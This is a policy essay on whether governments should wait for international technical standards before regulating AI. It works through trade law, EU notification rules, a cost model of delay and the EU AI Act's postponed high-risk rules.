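# Waiting for International Standards Before Regulating AI

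## What it means to wait for an international standard

A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out how to meet or test a requirement. Following one is voluntary unless a law makes it binding. An international standard is a standard or model rule agreed above the national level, for example in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a United Nations forum or the Basel Committee of banking supervisors. Governments considering rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often defer them, either postponing a domestic rule or making none, and give as a reason that the international standards are unfinished. Such deferrals are older than AI. Governments have put off rules for cars, banks and connected household devices for much the same reason.

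### The case for waiting and the case against

The argument for waiting starts from the cost of divergence. A firm that sells one AI system in thirty countries may face thirty sets of documents and tests, and at worst two duties that no single product can meet. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe firms that no longer know which frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. They point to datasets of more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards related to it. Their remedy is deliberate overlap between countries' rules, for instance by writing the same standard into several national laws. They expect this to ease trade, to lower the barrier for new firms and to stop multinationals from shopping for the mildest regulator. (Google's charitable arm paid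 for the work, though the team reports no conflict of interest.)

A country with a few million inhabitants has a further reason to wait, because its government may employ hardly anyone who can judge a robustness test for a language model. An international committee lets it use other countries' experts. A shared standard also lets a regulator that trusts the test accept results from abroad, as many countries do with vehicles.

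A rule written early may also be a bad one. Standards assume test methods that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, and Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* why this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different outputs to the same input. Benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and a small shift in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Developers also keep changing their models after selling them. A legislature that specifies a test under these conditions may well choose the wrong one. If it leaves the test open, every provider has to devise its own way to prove adequacy, and assessors have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across providers. A duty that nobody knows how to check may protect few people even when it is in force. This is probably the best argument for waiting,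 since it does not depend on trade.

One argument against waiting is that harm continues in the meantime. A standard published in three years will not help an applicant whom a faulty recruitment system rejects today. The delay can also have permanent effects through grandfathering, the practice of exempting products already on the market when a rule begins to apply.

The standard may also never come, because a committee that works by consensus has no duty to finish. The difficulties that Bisconti and Galisai list, such as immature methods, make an early law risky but also slow down the standard. They add that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The thresholds have to come from separate profiles for each field. A government that waits for the general standard may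 therefore find that the threshold it needs belongs in a profile nobody has begun. AI systems also keep changing while the committee works. Researchers often express the pace as a doubling time, the time in which a measured quantity, such as the length of task an AI system can finish, doubles. If a committee needs several doubling times to agree, its standard will describe systems that firms have since replaced.

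The people who write the standard are also not always in a hurry. Committee work takes years of expert time, which a large company can pay for more easily than a consumer group can. A company that benefits from having no rule therefore has a reason to take part and no reason to push for a quick finish. Engineers who want a thorough text will also lengthen the work, so delay does not necessarily imply bad faith.

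Much of the disagreement comes from running two claims together. It is plausible that a common standard would be better than thirty national rules. It does not follow that no rule is better than a national rule until the standard comes. To reach that conclusion the argument needs something like the following premises:

1. A common standard would be better than divergent national rules.
2. A standard that covers the risk in question is on its way and will arrive within a reasonable time.
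3. A domestic rule made now would probably differ from the standard, and aligning the two later would be costly.
4. That cost is greater than the net benefit of having the rule in the meantime.

Faveri and colleagues argue for the first premise. The other three are factual claims, and whether they are true varies from case to case. A government can therefore be wrong about all three even if it is right about the first.

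### Who writes standards, and how they become law

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is organised the same way and covers electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint subcommittee on AI. Standards at both organisations go through fixed stages. First, the members of the relevant committee vote on whether to take up a proposed standard. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it, often in several rounds. Next, the draft goes to all national members for comment and a vote. It passes if two thirds of the countries active in the committee approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. After a final vote, which the committee can sometimes skip, ISO or the IEC publishes the standard.

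Europe has three standards bodies of its own. CEN covers most products, CENELEC covers electrical ones, and ETSI covers telecommunications. Only ETSI admits companies directly as members. A harmonised standard is one that these bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a European Union (EU) law. Bisconti and Galisai describe the steps. The Commission's request names the legal provisions that need support and gives target dates. For AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, then drafts the standards. An annex maps each requirement in the draft to a provision of the law, and Commission-appointed consultants check the mapping. The national standards bodies comment and vote formally. Finally, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

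Only that citation has legal effect. It creates a presumption of conformity, so a product that follows the cited standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker may comply in another way, but must then justify its own method. If suitable harmonised standards are missing, some laws allow the Commission to adopt technical requirements itself, called common specifications.

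Governments themselves negotiate the regulations at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva. Under a 1958 treaty, these regulations bind the countries that choose to apply them. Those countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell it, and they practise mutual recognition, so one country's approval holds in the others. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies and the authority checks afterwards. The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors, mostly from the larger economies, and its texts have no legal force until each member writes them into domestic rules. The most direct way to make a standard binding on firms is for a legislature to name it in a statute.

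A European harmonised standard is regional rather than international, though it may adopt an international text, and under the Vienna Agreement CEN and ISO can develop a single text in parallel. Politicians make the same argument for waiting for either kind, because each would provide one text in place of many and each comes from a body that the government does not control. A harmonised standard usually follows a law, because the Commission requests it to support one, so waiting for it tends to mean delaying duties that a legislature has already approved. An international standard needs no law behind it, and waiting for one can mean that a legislature never votes. The European arrangement also has a fallback in the common specifications, whereas no authority can step in and write the text if an ISO committee stalls.

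### Four decisions that go by the same name

A government that waits for an international standard may be doing any of four things, and the best way to tell which is to ask what happens if the standard does not arrive.

A government can wait without passing any law. It follows the international work and perhaps sends experts to the standards committee. If the committee fails, the law stays as it is, and ministers have no deadline for returning to the question.

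A legislature may instead pass a law whose duties apply only once a standard is ready, or once some authority declares it ready. This gives an unelected committee control over when the law takes effect. A backstop date, when the duties apply even if the standard isn't ready, removes most of this difficulty. Without one, the duties would never apply if the standard were never finished.

A different way to wait is to postpone a law that has already passed, as the EU did with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These are systems for uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and the Act sets its strictest product requirements for them. Some firms had prepared for the original date, so the postponement rewards those that had not. If the new date is fixed, the duties apply from that day whether or not the standard is finished, and lawmakers who want more time have to ask for it openly.

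Finally, a government may regulate at once and plan to align with the standard later. Its interim rule contains a review date or a clause that lets the regulator accept the standard once it appears. If the standard never appears, the interim rule stays in force. Under this approach, the risk falls on firms, which may have to change their products or paperwork a second time.

### Whether the law requires anyone to wait

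The provision in trade law that comes closest to forbidding a country to regulate ahead of an international standard is Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the treaty on product rules that binds WTO members. It applies where members need technical regulations and "relevant international standards exist or their completion is imminent". Members must then use those standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their own rules. The Tokyo Round code of the 1970s, which predates the WTO but appears among its documents as *Technical Barriers to Trade*, already contained the same condition.

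The agreement does not define "imminent". On any ordinary reading, the term covers a standard in its final vote but not one in its first draft, with some room for dispute in between. More importantly, Article 2.4 governs the content of a rule, not its timing. A member that wants to regulate while a standard is in its last stage can base its rule on the near-final draft and does not have to wait for publication.

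As an exception, members need not use a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, for instance because of fundamental climatic or geographical factors or fundamental technological problems. These examples are not exhaustive, and neither is the list of legitimate objectives, which includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices and human health or safety. A separate code for standards bodies in the same treaty also lists "an insufficient level of protection" as a ground for departing from an international standard. Article 2.4 does not include those words, although the treaty's preamble recognises that countries may protect health and life at the levels they consider appropriate.

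Article 2.9 sets out the ordinary procedure for regulating when no international standard exists. If the planned rule may significantly affect trade, the government must publish a notice early, notify the other members through the WTO's secretariat, supply copies on request, and allow reasonable time for written comments, which it must take into account. This procedure would make no sense if the absence of a standard barred the rule. Under Article 2.10, a member that faces or expects an urgent threat to safety, health, the environment or its national security may omit as many of these steps as it thinks necessary, provided that it notifies the others immediately upon adopting the rule and hears their comments afterwards. It may also skip the reasonable interval that Article 2.12 otherwise requires between publication and entry into force. Urgency does not remove the duty to use an existing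 standard, so a government that wants to depart from one must rely on the exception in Article 2.4.

A country that regulates before an international standard exists gives up some legal comfort. Under Article 2.5, a rule that pursues one of the named objectives and accords with international standards is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut this. A rule that precedes the standard gets no such presumption. The country must also expect to revisit its rule, because the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2002, in a dispute between Peru and the European Communities over the labelling of sardines, that Article 2.4 applies to regulations already in force. The treaty therefore fits the fourth decision quite well, which is to regulate, notify, and align the rule with the standard when it comes.

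The WTO agreement covers products but not services, so a rule about an AI system that customers reach only over the internet may fall outside it. The agreement also treats a body as international only if membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. CEN and CENELEC are regional bodies by that test, so Article 2.4 gives no reason to wait for their harmonised standards.

Inside the EU, the stricter *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) does impose a pause. Member states must send drafts of national technical regulations to the Commission and then wait through a standstill period before adopting them. The directive covers online services as well as products. The standstill is measured in months from the day the Commission receives the draft, and its length depends on what happens after that.

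| Event after notification | Products | Online services | Voluntary agreements with a public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The Commission or another member state issues a detailed opinion that the draft may create a barrier | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| The Commission announces that it intends to propose or adopt a binding EU act | 12 | no extension | no extension |
| The Commission finds that a proposed EU act already covers the matter | 12 | 12 | no extension |
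| The Council adopts a first-reading position during a 12-month standstill | 18 | 18 | does not arise |

Most drafts face at least the standstill in the first row. For example, the Commission received a draft from Luxembourg on 17 August 2026, and the standstill for it ends on 18 November (European Commission, *Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

Under the directive, only a planned or proposed binding EU directive, regulation or decision triggers the longest standstills, of 12 and 18 months. An unfinished standard at CEN or ISO does not extend the standstill. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* describes the ground more loosely as "harmonisation work" that is planned or under way, which a reader might take to include work on standards. The obligation to wait ends as soon as the Commission gives up its plan or withdraws its proposal, or the act is adopted.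 Member states may also skip the standstill for urgent reasons, where serious and unforeseeable circumstances affect public health or safety or, for online services, public policy and in particular the protection of minors.

Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, national standards bodies may not do anything that could prejudice a harmonised standard while it is being prepared. This duty does not apply to parliaments. EU law can also stop a member state from making its own rules when an EU regulation already covers the subject, but in that case its citizens have the EU's rule.

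None of these provisions requires a government to wait for a standard that is still far off. The longest pause they impose is eighteen months. It binds only EU member states, and its purpose is to allow time for legislation.

### When waiting has value

Waiting for an international standard is a choice that has to be justified by weighing its benefits against its harms, and economists have a fairly exact account of these. In a 1974 article on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people cannot undo a step and expect to learn more later, a positive expected return is not enough to justify taking it, because keeping the option open also has value. People who favour waiting can use this argument, since a premature rule may lock firms into the wrong test. But the argument supports whichever course is easier to reverse. That can favour regulating early,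 because a parliament can amend a rule, though with some difficulty, while a death that the rule would have prevented is permanent.

A simple model makes the trade-off visible. Suppose that a domestic rule would prevent harm worth *h* a year and would cost firms *c* a year, and that the standard is *T* years away. With probability *p* the standard will differ from the rule so much that firms and regulators have to adapt, at a cost of *K*. After that, both paths lead to the same place. Acting now is better than waiting when

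(*h* − *c*) × *T* > *p* × *K*.

If *h* is 10 million euros, *c* is 4 million, *p* is one half and *K* is 12 million, the right-hand side is 6 million and the left-hand side grows by 6 million a year, so the two are equal after one year. The government should therefore wait for a standard that is six months away. If the standard takes three years, the interim rule is better by 12 million euros. A clause for later alignment lowers *K*, and if *K* falls to 4 million, the break-even point falls to four months.

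The model leaves out a good deal. Nobody can put a firm figure on *h* for most uses of AI, and if the rule costs more than the harm it prevents, *h* − *c* is negative and the rule isn't justified however long the wait. The standard's arrival date is also uncertain, so *T* has to be an average, and rare long delays can raise it considerably. A one-in-ten chance of a twenty-year wait contributes two years to that average. The model also treats knowledge as arriving by itself, but an interim rule can produce test results and incident reports that a standards committee would otherwise lack.

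### Research on arguments for delay

A government that waits may not be doing so because of such a calculation. The closest research on why governments wait concerns climate policy. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) identified twelve arguments that people use to justify doing nothing, or too little, about climate change while accepting that it is a problem. They sorted these into four groups: passing responsibility to others, promoting solutions that change little, stressing the downsides of policy, and giving up. Waiting for an international standard most resembles the first group, which includes the claim that other countries will take advantage of any country that leads. Lamb and colleagues grant that such arguments address a real problem of fairness, but they criticize speakers for setting unrealistic conditions and implying that they will consider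 acting only after others do.

The research team drew the list from its own expertise and refined it with testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from four countries. The list classifies arguments for delay but does not measure how much delay any of them has caused. The parallel with product rules is also imperfect. When one country cuts its emissions, most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, which makes it tempting to let others go first. A safety rule for cars or recruitment software mainly protects people in the country that adopts it, so "others first" is a weaker excuse for delaying such a rule than for delaying climate action. The excuse is somewhat stronger for AI systems whose harms cross borders.

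Lamb and colleagues also concede that arguments for delay often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. Stern (2020) replied in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that advocates of action can cause delay too, for instance by insisting on transformational change and rejecting incremental steps. Campaigners who reject a modest interim rule on AI because it falls short of a comprehensive law would make the same mistake.

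In *Intent in climate delay discourses*, Lamb and Mattila (2025) examine how to tell a sincere reason from a pretext. They take up a criticism by Pflieger and De Pryck that the same argument can mean different things depending on who makes it. They reviewed the studies that cite the earlier work and found that researchers judge intent mostly by a speaker's interests, behaviour and track record. Because motives are invisible, they recommend estimating how likely it is that a speaker intends to mislead, based on what an observer can check, such as a gap between words and deeds.

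The same checks apply to a government that says it is waiting for a standard. One can look at whether it has named the standard and a date, whether it is preparing a law to go with the standard, and whether it adopted earlier standards once they appeared. One can also check the committee's attendance list to see whether the government sends experts. Article 2.6 of the WTO agreement requires members that expect to regulate a product to play a full part, within the limits of their resources, in preparing the international standard for it. A government that has the resources to send experts but sends none is helping to delay the standard it says it is waiting for.

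## The European Union's postponed rules for high-risk AI

European Union legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI after passing them, mainly because the harmonised standards were late. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply in two steps, in August 2026 and August 2027. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first step, an amending law took effect that moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

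The two steps correspond to two groups of systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, for instance on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system that serves as a safety component in such a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. Providers in both groups must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and documentation, inform users and allow human oversight. They must also have a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before selling. Their systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the Act largely leaves the standards to specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

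### From the first request to the first standard

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a bill, and gave them until April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. But Parliament and the member states kept amending the bill into 2024, and the final text appeared that July, leaving the standards' drafters nine months. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays.

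The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, after its deadline had passed. The new version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), lists ten subjects and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. It seems unlikely that anyone planned around that date. In September the committee's secretary presented *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025) to the member states. The presentation puts the new deadline at August 2026 and projects the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of that year, so at best they would have arrived together with the duties they supported.

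CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. On 30 September 2025 their technical board stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the request. Two weeks later it adopted the package described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The package lets a draft skip the formal vote if it is approved at the public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body. In that case, the committee deals with the comments in the next edition. A small group of experts already active in the committee was to finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the working groups for final comments. The aim was to have the standards by the end of 2026.

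Some experts in the working groups had concerns about these decisions, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The concerns are reasonable, because an objection that would once have changed the text may now wait for the second edition while firms rely on the first. The European Commission still reviews the substance of each standard and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

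On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package that, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), aimed to reduce administrative burdens for business. The high-risk rules would apply to sensitive uses six months, and to products twelve months, after the Commission decided that standards or other support tools were available. Even without that decision, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament and the Council removed the link to the Commission's decision and made the two dates fixed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

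The change to fixed dates had a disadvantage for the people the rules protect, because under the trigger the duties could have started early if the committee had finished early, although this was unlikely. Fixed dates let firms plan and remove an incentive to delay the standards. Under the trigger, a company with experts on the committee could have benefited from each month of slow drafting, up to the backstop date. Now the company gains nothing from a late standard and may be worse off.

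The first standard, EN 18286, arrived that summer. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and it supports Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. It seems to have gone through a formal vote after all, since CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the vote on formal approval closed on 11 June. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity for the way it organises its work, but not for the accuracy of its system or the quality of its data. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything".

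The rest are missing. The table shows the status of the request's ten subjects in the November 2025 newsletter and in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

| Subject | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | in public enquiry | published |
| Risk management | working group settling disputed clauses | under development |
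| Data quality, including bias | working drafts expected in December | under development |
| Logging | new scope approved; related ISO/IEC draft about to go to ballot | under development |
| Transparency | new scope approved | under development |
| Human oversight | new scope approved | under development |
| Accuracy | new scope approved; drafts for vision and language in progress | drafts for vision and language under development |
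| Robustness | new scope approved | no general European draft among the major projects |
| Cybersecurity | draft with the Commission for preview | under development |
| Conformity assessment | no stage reported | under development |

*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as still the only harmonised standard and the others as in development.

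The timeline of EN 18286 suggests whether the remaining standards will be ready for the new dates. Its working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, and the Commission cited the finished standard exactly a year later. At that pace, a working group must agree on its draft by early December 2026 for the standard to be cited by 2 December 2027. Skipping the formal vote would save some months, but disagreement among the experts would add them back. The risk management standard looks likely to be ready in time. *AI Risk Management* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, lists a June 2026 edition of the draft. That edition is now marked as withdrawn, which may only mean that the comment period has ended. The prospects for the standards on data quality and bias are harder to judge, because the committee did not expect working drafts of them until the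 end of 2025. The Commission's request for the standards also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to issue a third one.

### Why the standards were late

In its secretary's presentation, the committee explains that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. CEN and CENELEC call the participation the widest ever in European AI standardisation, with organisations from more than twenty countries. Newcomers have the same right to comment as experienced members, and the working group has to resolve every comment. In November 2025 the group on risk management was still going clause by clause through requests to reconsider its text.

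JTC 21 spent some of its effort on work outside the request. In July 2026 it had 18 published documents and 35 in development, far more than the request called for. One of the few full European standards it had finished by then, EN 18274, sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, a subject that does not appear in the request. The freeze on new projects in September 2025 suggests that the technical board saw the problem, but it came five months after the original deadline.

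The members also disagreed about content, and an existing international standard helped less than might be expected. ISO and the IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, in 2023. The European Commission concluded that this standard could not support Article 17, because it is based on a different understanding of "risk" and its management system has a different overall objective. Organisations ordinarily manage risks to their own goals, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The revised request allows the European standards to build on ISO or IEC texts only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. JTC 21 therefore had to write much of the material afresh. For logging, it worked in parallel with ISO, so it depended on ISO's timetable as well as its own.

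The EU case does not fit the usual argument for waiting. An international standard had already been published for one of the ten subjects, but the Commission rejected it and waited for a European one. This was probably right on the merits, but a government that rejects the international standard can no longer justify delay by saying it wants a common one.

Many of the disputes stem from choices that engineers cannot settle by testing. When the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the standards, the Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broader discretionary choices about how providers design high-risk systems and how people use them. One such choice is how much a recruitment tool's error rates may differ between men and women. Experts from twenty countries may agree on how to measure the difference but disagree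 on the limit.

Finally, the Commission asked for more than the available test methods could easily provide. Its request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria", and the checklist it uses to review drafts requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Bisconti and Galisai point out that AI often lacks reproducible tests. When a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the deadline, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and the way the standards fitted together. These problems suggest that the committee had not yet settled what the set of standards should look like, and so do later changes. In November 2025 the framework had one part covering logging, transparency and oversight, but by July 2026 it had a separate part for each.

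### Whether the duties needed the standards

The legislators gave their official reason for the postponement in two recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. In recital 2 they wrote that late standards and late national frameworks had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". In recital 40 they blamed the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, as well as delays in setting up the national authorities. They added that these delays put the effective application of the duties at risk and could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

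Only part of this concerns standards bodies. The Commission itself writes the common specifications and guidance. Member states are responsible for national authorities, and the Act's chapter on governance had applied since August 2025. The institutions that postponed companies' duties were therefore partly citing their own delays. Their reason could still be true, since a firm cannot register with an authority that does not exist, but finishing the standards on time might not have been enough to keep the original date.

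How much a missing standard matters depends on the type of system. For most sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the Act requires the provider to carry out its own conformity assessment whether or not a standard exists. The assessment is harder without a standard, but the provider can still sell the system lawfully.

Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. In a member state that had not yet designated any notified bodies, the lack of standards would in effect have banned new products. Some manufacturers of regulated products face a similar problem, since they can avoid an outside assessment only by applying harmonised standards that cover all the requirements.

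These are strong grounds for a delay, but a narrower delay would have addressed them. The legislators dealt with part of the bottleneck directly. Assessors already approved under the product laws may now assess high-risk AI on certain conditions, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Yet the legislators postponed the rules for recruitment and credit scoring by sixteen months and those for products by only twelve, even though the lack of a standard does not prevent recruitment and credit-scoring systems from being sold. The longer delay is still defensible, because a self-assessment without an agreed standard may be little more than paperwork, and a supervisor would struggle to show that it was wrong. But this argument concerns the quality of compliance, and it is weaker than the argument that compliance was impossible.

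The new dates could come under the same pressure. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have the support measures in place "in due time", but a recital is not enforceable. The amending law also requires the Commission to request further documents to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. These documents must build on the harmonised standards cited under the AI Act, most of which do not exist yet. Manufacturers could well point to these documents in 2028 as another reason to wait.

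### The substitute that the Commission did not use

Article 41 of the Act provides a remedy for late standards. The Commission may adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies miss the deadline in its request and it expects no suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable period. A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows cited standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline in April 2025 and again in August, so the first condition was met. It was debatable whether the second was, because the committee always expected its standards to be about a year away.

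The Commission chose not to use the power. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans at that stage to develop common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It reasoned that the standards process produces texts that reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

That is a reason to prefer a standard to a specification, but it does not justify sixteen months with neither. The Commission's position is also odd, because it would step in if a standard was poor but not if there was none. Five months after the reply, recital 40 listed the delayed availability of common specifications among the reasons for postponing the law, although the Commission, which is responsible for them, had decided not to write any.

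The Commission could have given better reasons. Common specifications would have had to rely on the same immature test methods as the standards, and a dozen officials who can review a draft might not be able to write one. Firms that had adapted to a specification would have had to adapt again when the standard came. Work on an official text might also have drawn experts away from the committee just when it needed them. These reasons are strong for accuracy or robustness but much weaker for quality management, where the working group had agreed on a complete draft in October 2025. A common specification modelled on that draft could perhaps have been in force by August 2026 if the Commission had settled the copyright question with CEN and CENELEC.

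The EU was mostly sincere by the tests that Lamb and Mattila's work suggests. It named the standards and the dates, it had a law ready, and seven Commission officials followed the committee as observers. The main evidence against its sincerity is that it did not use the substitute.

### Systems that stay exempt

Under Article 111(2) of the Act, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Each postponement therefore exempts more systems. Recital 39 of the amending law clarifies that the exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the rules took effect may keep selling units of the same design "without any additional obligations, requirements or the need for additional certification".

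Under the original timetable, a company that launched a tool in March 2027 for ranking job applicants would have had to meet the requirements from the first day. The tool is now exempt, and the company can still sell it to a new customer in 2032 without complying, provided that the design hasn't changed. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to comply in full.

For products, the amendment delays the duties by one year but moves the cut-off for the exemption by two. The original Act set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for both groups of systems. The amended article ties the cut-off to the date on which each group's duties begin, which for products is 2 August 2028.

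The simple model of waiting in the previous section assumed that regulating now and waiting have the same outcome once the standard arrives. Grandfathering makes that assumption false. Suppose the delay adds *N* exempt types, the rule would have brought a net benefit of *b* a year for each, and providers significantly redesign a share *s* of them every year. The delay then causes a further loss of *N* × *b* / *s* after it ends. As an invented example, if providers launch 300 new types for sensitive uses each year, a sixteen-month delay adds 400 exempt types. If providers redesign a quarter of them each year, a type stays exempt for about four years on average, and the later loss is 1,600 × *b*. The loss during the sixteen months is much smaller, about 267 × *b*, because the new types have been on the market for only eight months on average when the period ends. On these figures, six sevenths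 of the loss comes after the rules start to apply.

The result depends on *s*, which may be high for AI. Developers update their models often, and a provider that replaces the underlying model every year may soon lose its exemption. But it is unclear which updates would end the exemption. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system never had that assessment. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to change an old design, even when a change would make it fairer or safer.

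A delay need not have any of these effects. The legislators gave providers and deployers of systems that public authorities use until 2 August 2030 to comply. They gave providers already on the market four months to meet the duty to mark AI-generated content. Recruitment and credit-scoring systems in private use have no such deadline. Adding one would have kept the extra preparation time and removed most of the lasting loss.

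### A ban without a standard

The law that postponed the high-risk rules also created two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Companies had just over four months to prepare after the law was published, with no harmonised standard to follow.

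The prohibitions cover general-purpose tools as well as those built to produce such material. The provider of a general image generator breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The legislators' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Regulators and courts decide what counts as sufficient.

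A standards committee could easily have spent three years on that question. The legislators decided that the harm was too urgent to wait, and accepted the kind of uncertainty that they had thought too burdensome for recruitment software. The two situations differ. An investigator can recognise a forbidden image, whereas unfair ranking of job applicants shows up only in statistics over many decisions. The high-risk rules also require documents and an assessment before sale, which are easier to prepare from a template. Still, the ban shows that EU legislators do not regard a technical standard as a precondition for regulating AI, even where the duty depends on technical safeguards.

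### Who wanted the delay and who opposed it

The public campaign for a pause peaked in July 2025, when the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year halt in an open letter. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and they wanted the halt to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause or grace period. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. It left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which are supported by a code of practice instead of standards.

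The companies got less than they had asked for, and their complaint about the high-risk rules was reasonable. A firm that designs its tests in 2025 and sees the standard in 2027 may have to do the work twice. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time. Their duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August. The Commission also had good reason to refuse a pause in July 2025, because announcing one would have signalled to the committee that its deadline no longer mattered, although the later reversal had some of that effect anyway.

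Trade unions and consumer groups object mainly that the delay gives companies more time while other people, such as applicants and borrowers, bear the risk. Days before the proposal, more than a hundred civil society organisations and unions had urged the Commission in an open letter not to reopen the AI Act and the EU's privacy laws. The legislators wrote that they meant to simplify compliance without reducing protection, but someone screened out by an exempt system in 2029 will have less protection.

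These groups help develop standards rather than opposing them. The trade union confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of the committee's working groups. The EU gives ANEC only about 1.37 million euros a year, and the confederation 366,000, for standards work on every kind of product. Long procedures are expensive for them, as the Commission acknowledged, but the October shortcuts also put them at a disadvantage by moving the drafting to a smaller group.

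Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objects instead that a few large companies dominate the committee. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to require consultants to name their clients. By its own count earlier that year, company and consultancy staff made up just over half of the committee's members. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The reply cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

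Outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who the others work for. The Commission says that even it can see only which national body appointed an expert. The "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, which is what the complainants want to find out. The Commission replied that companies must take part because they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every AI provider. This is a fair objection to excluding companies, but not to publishing their names.

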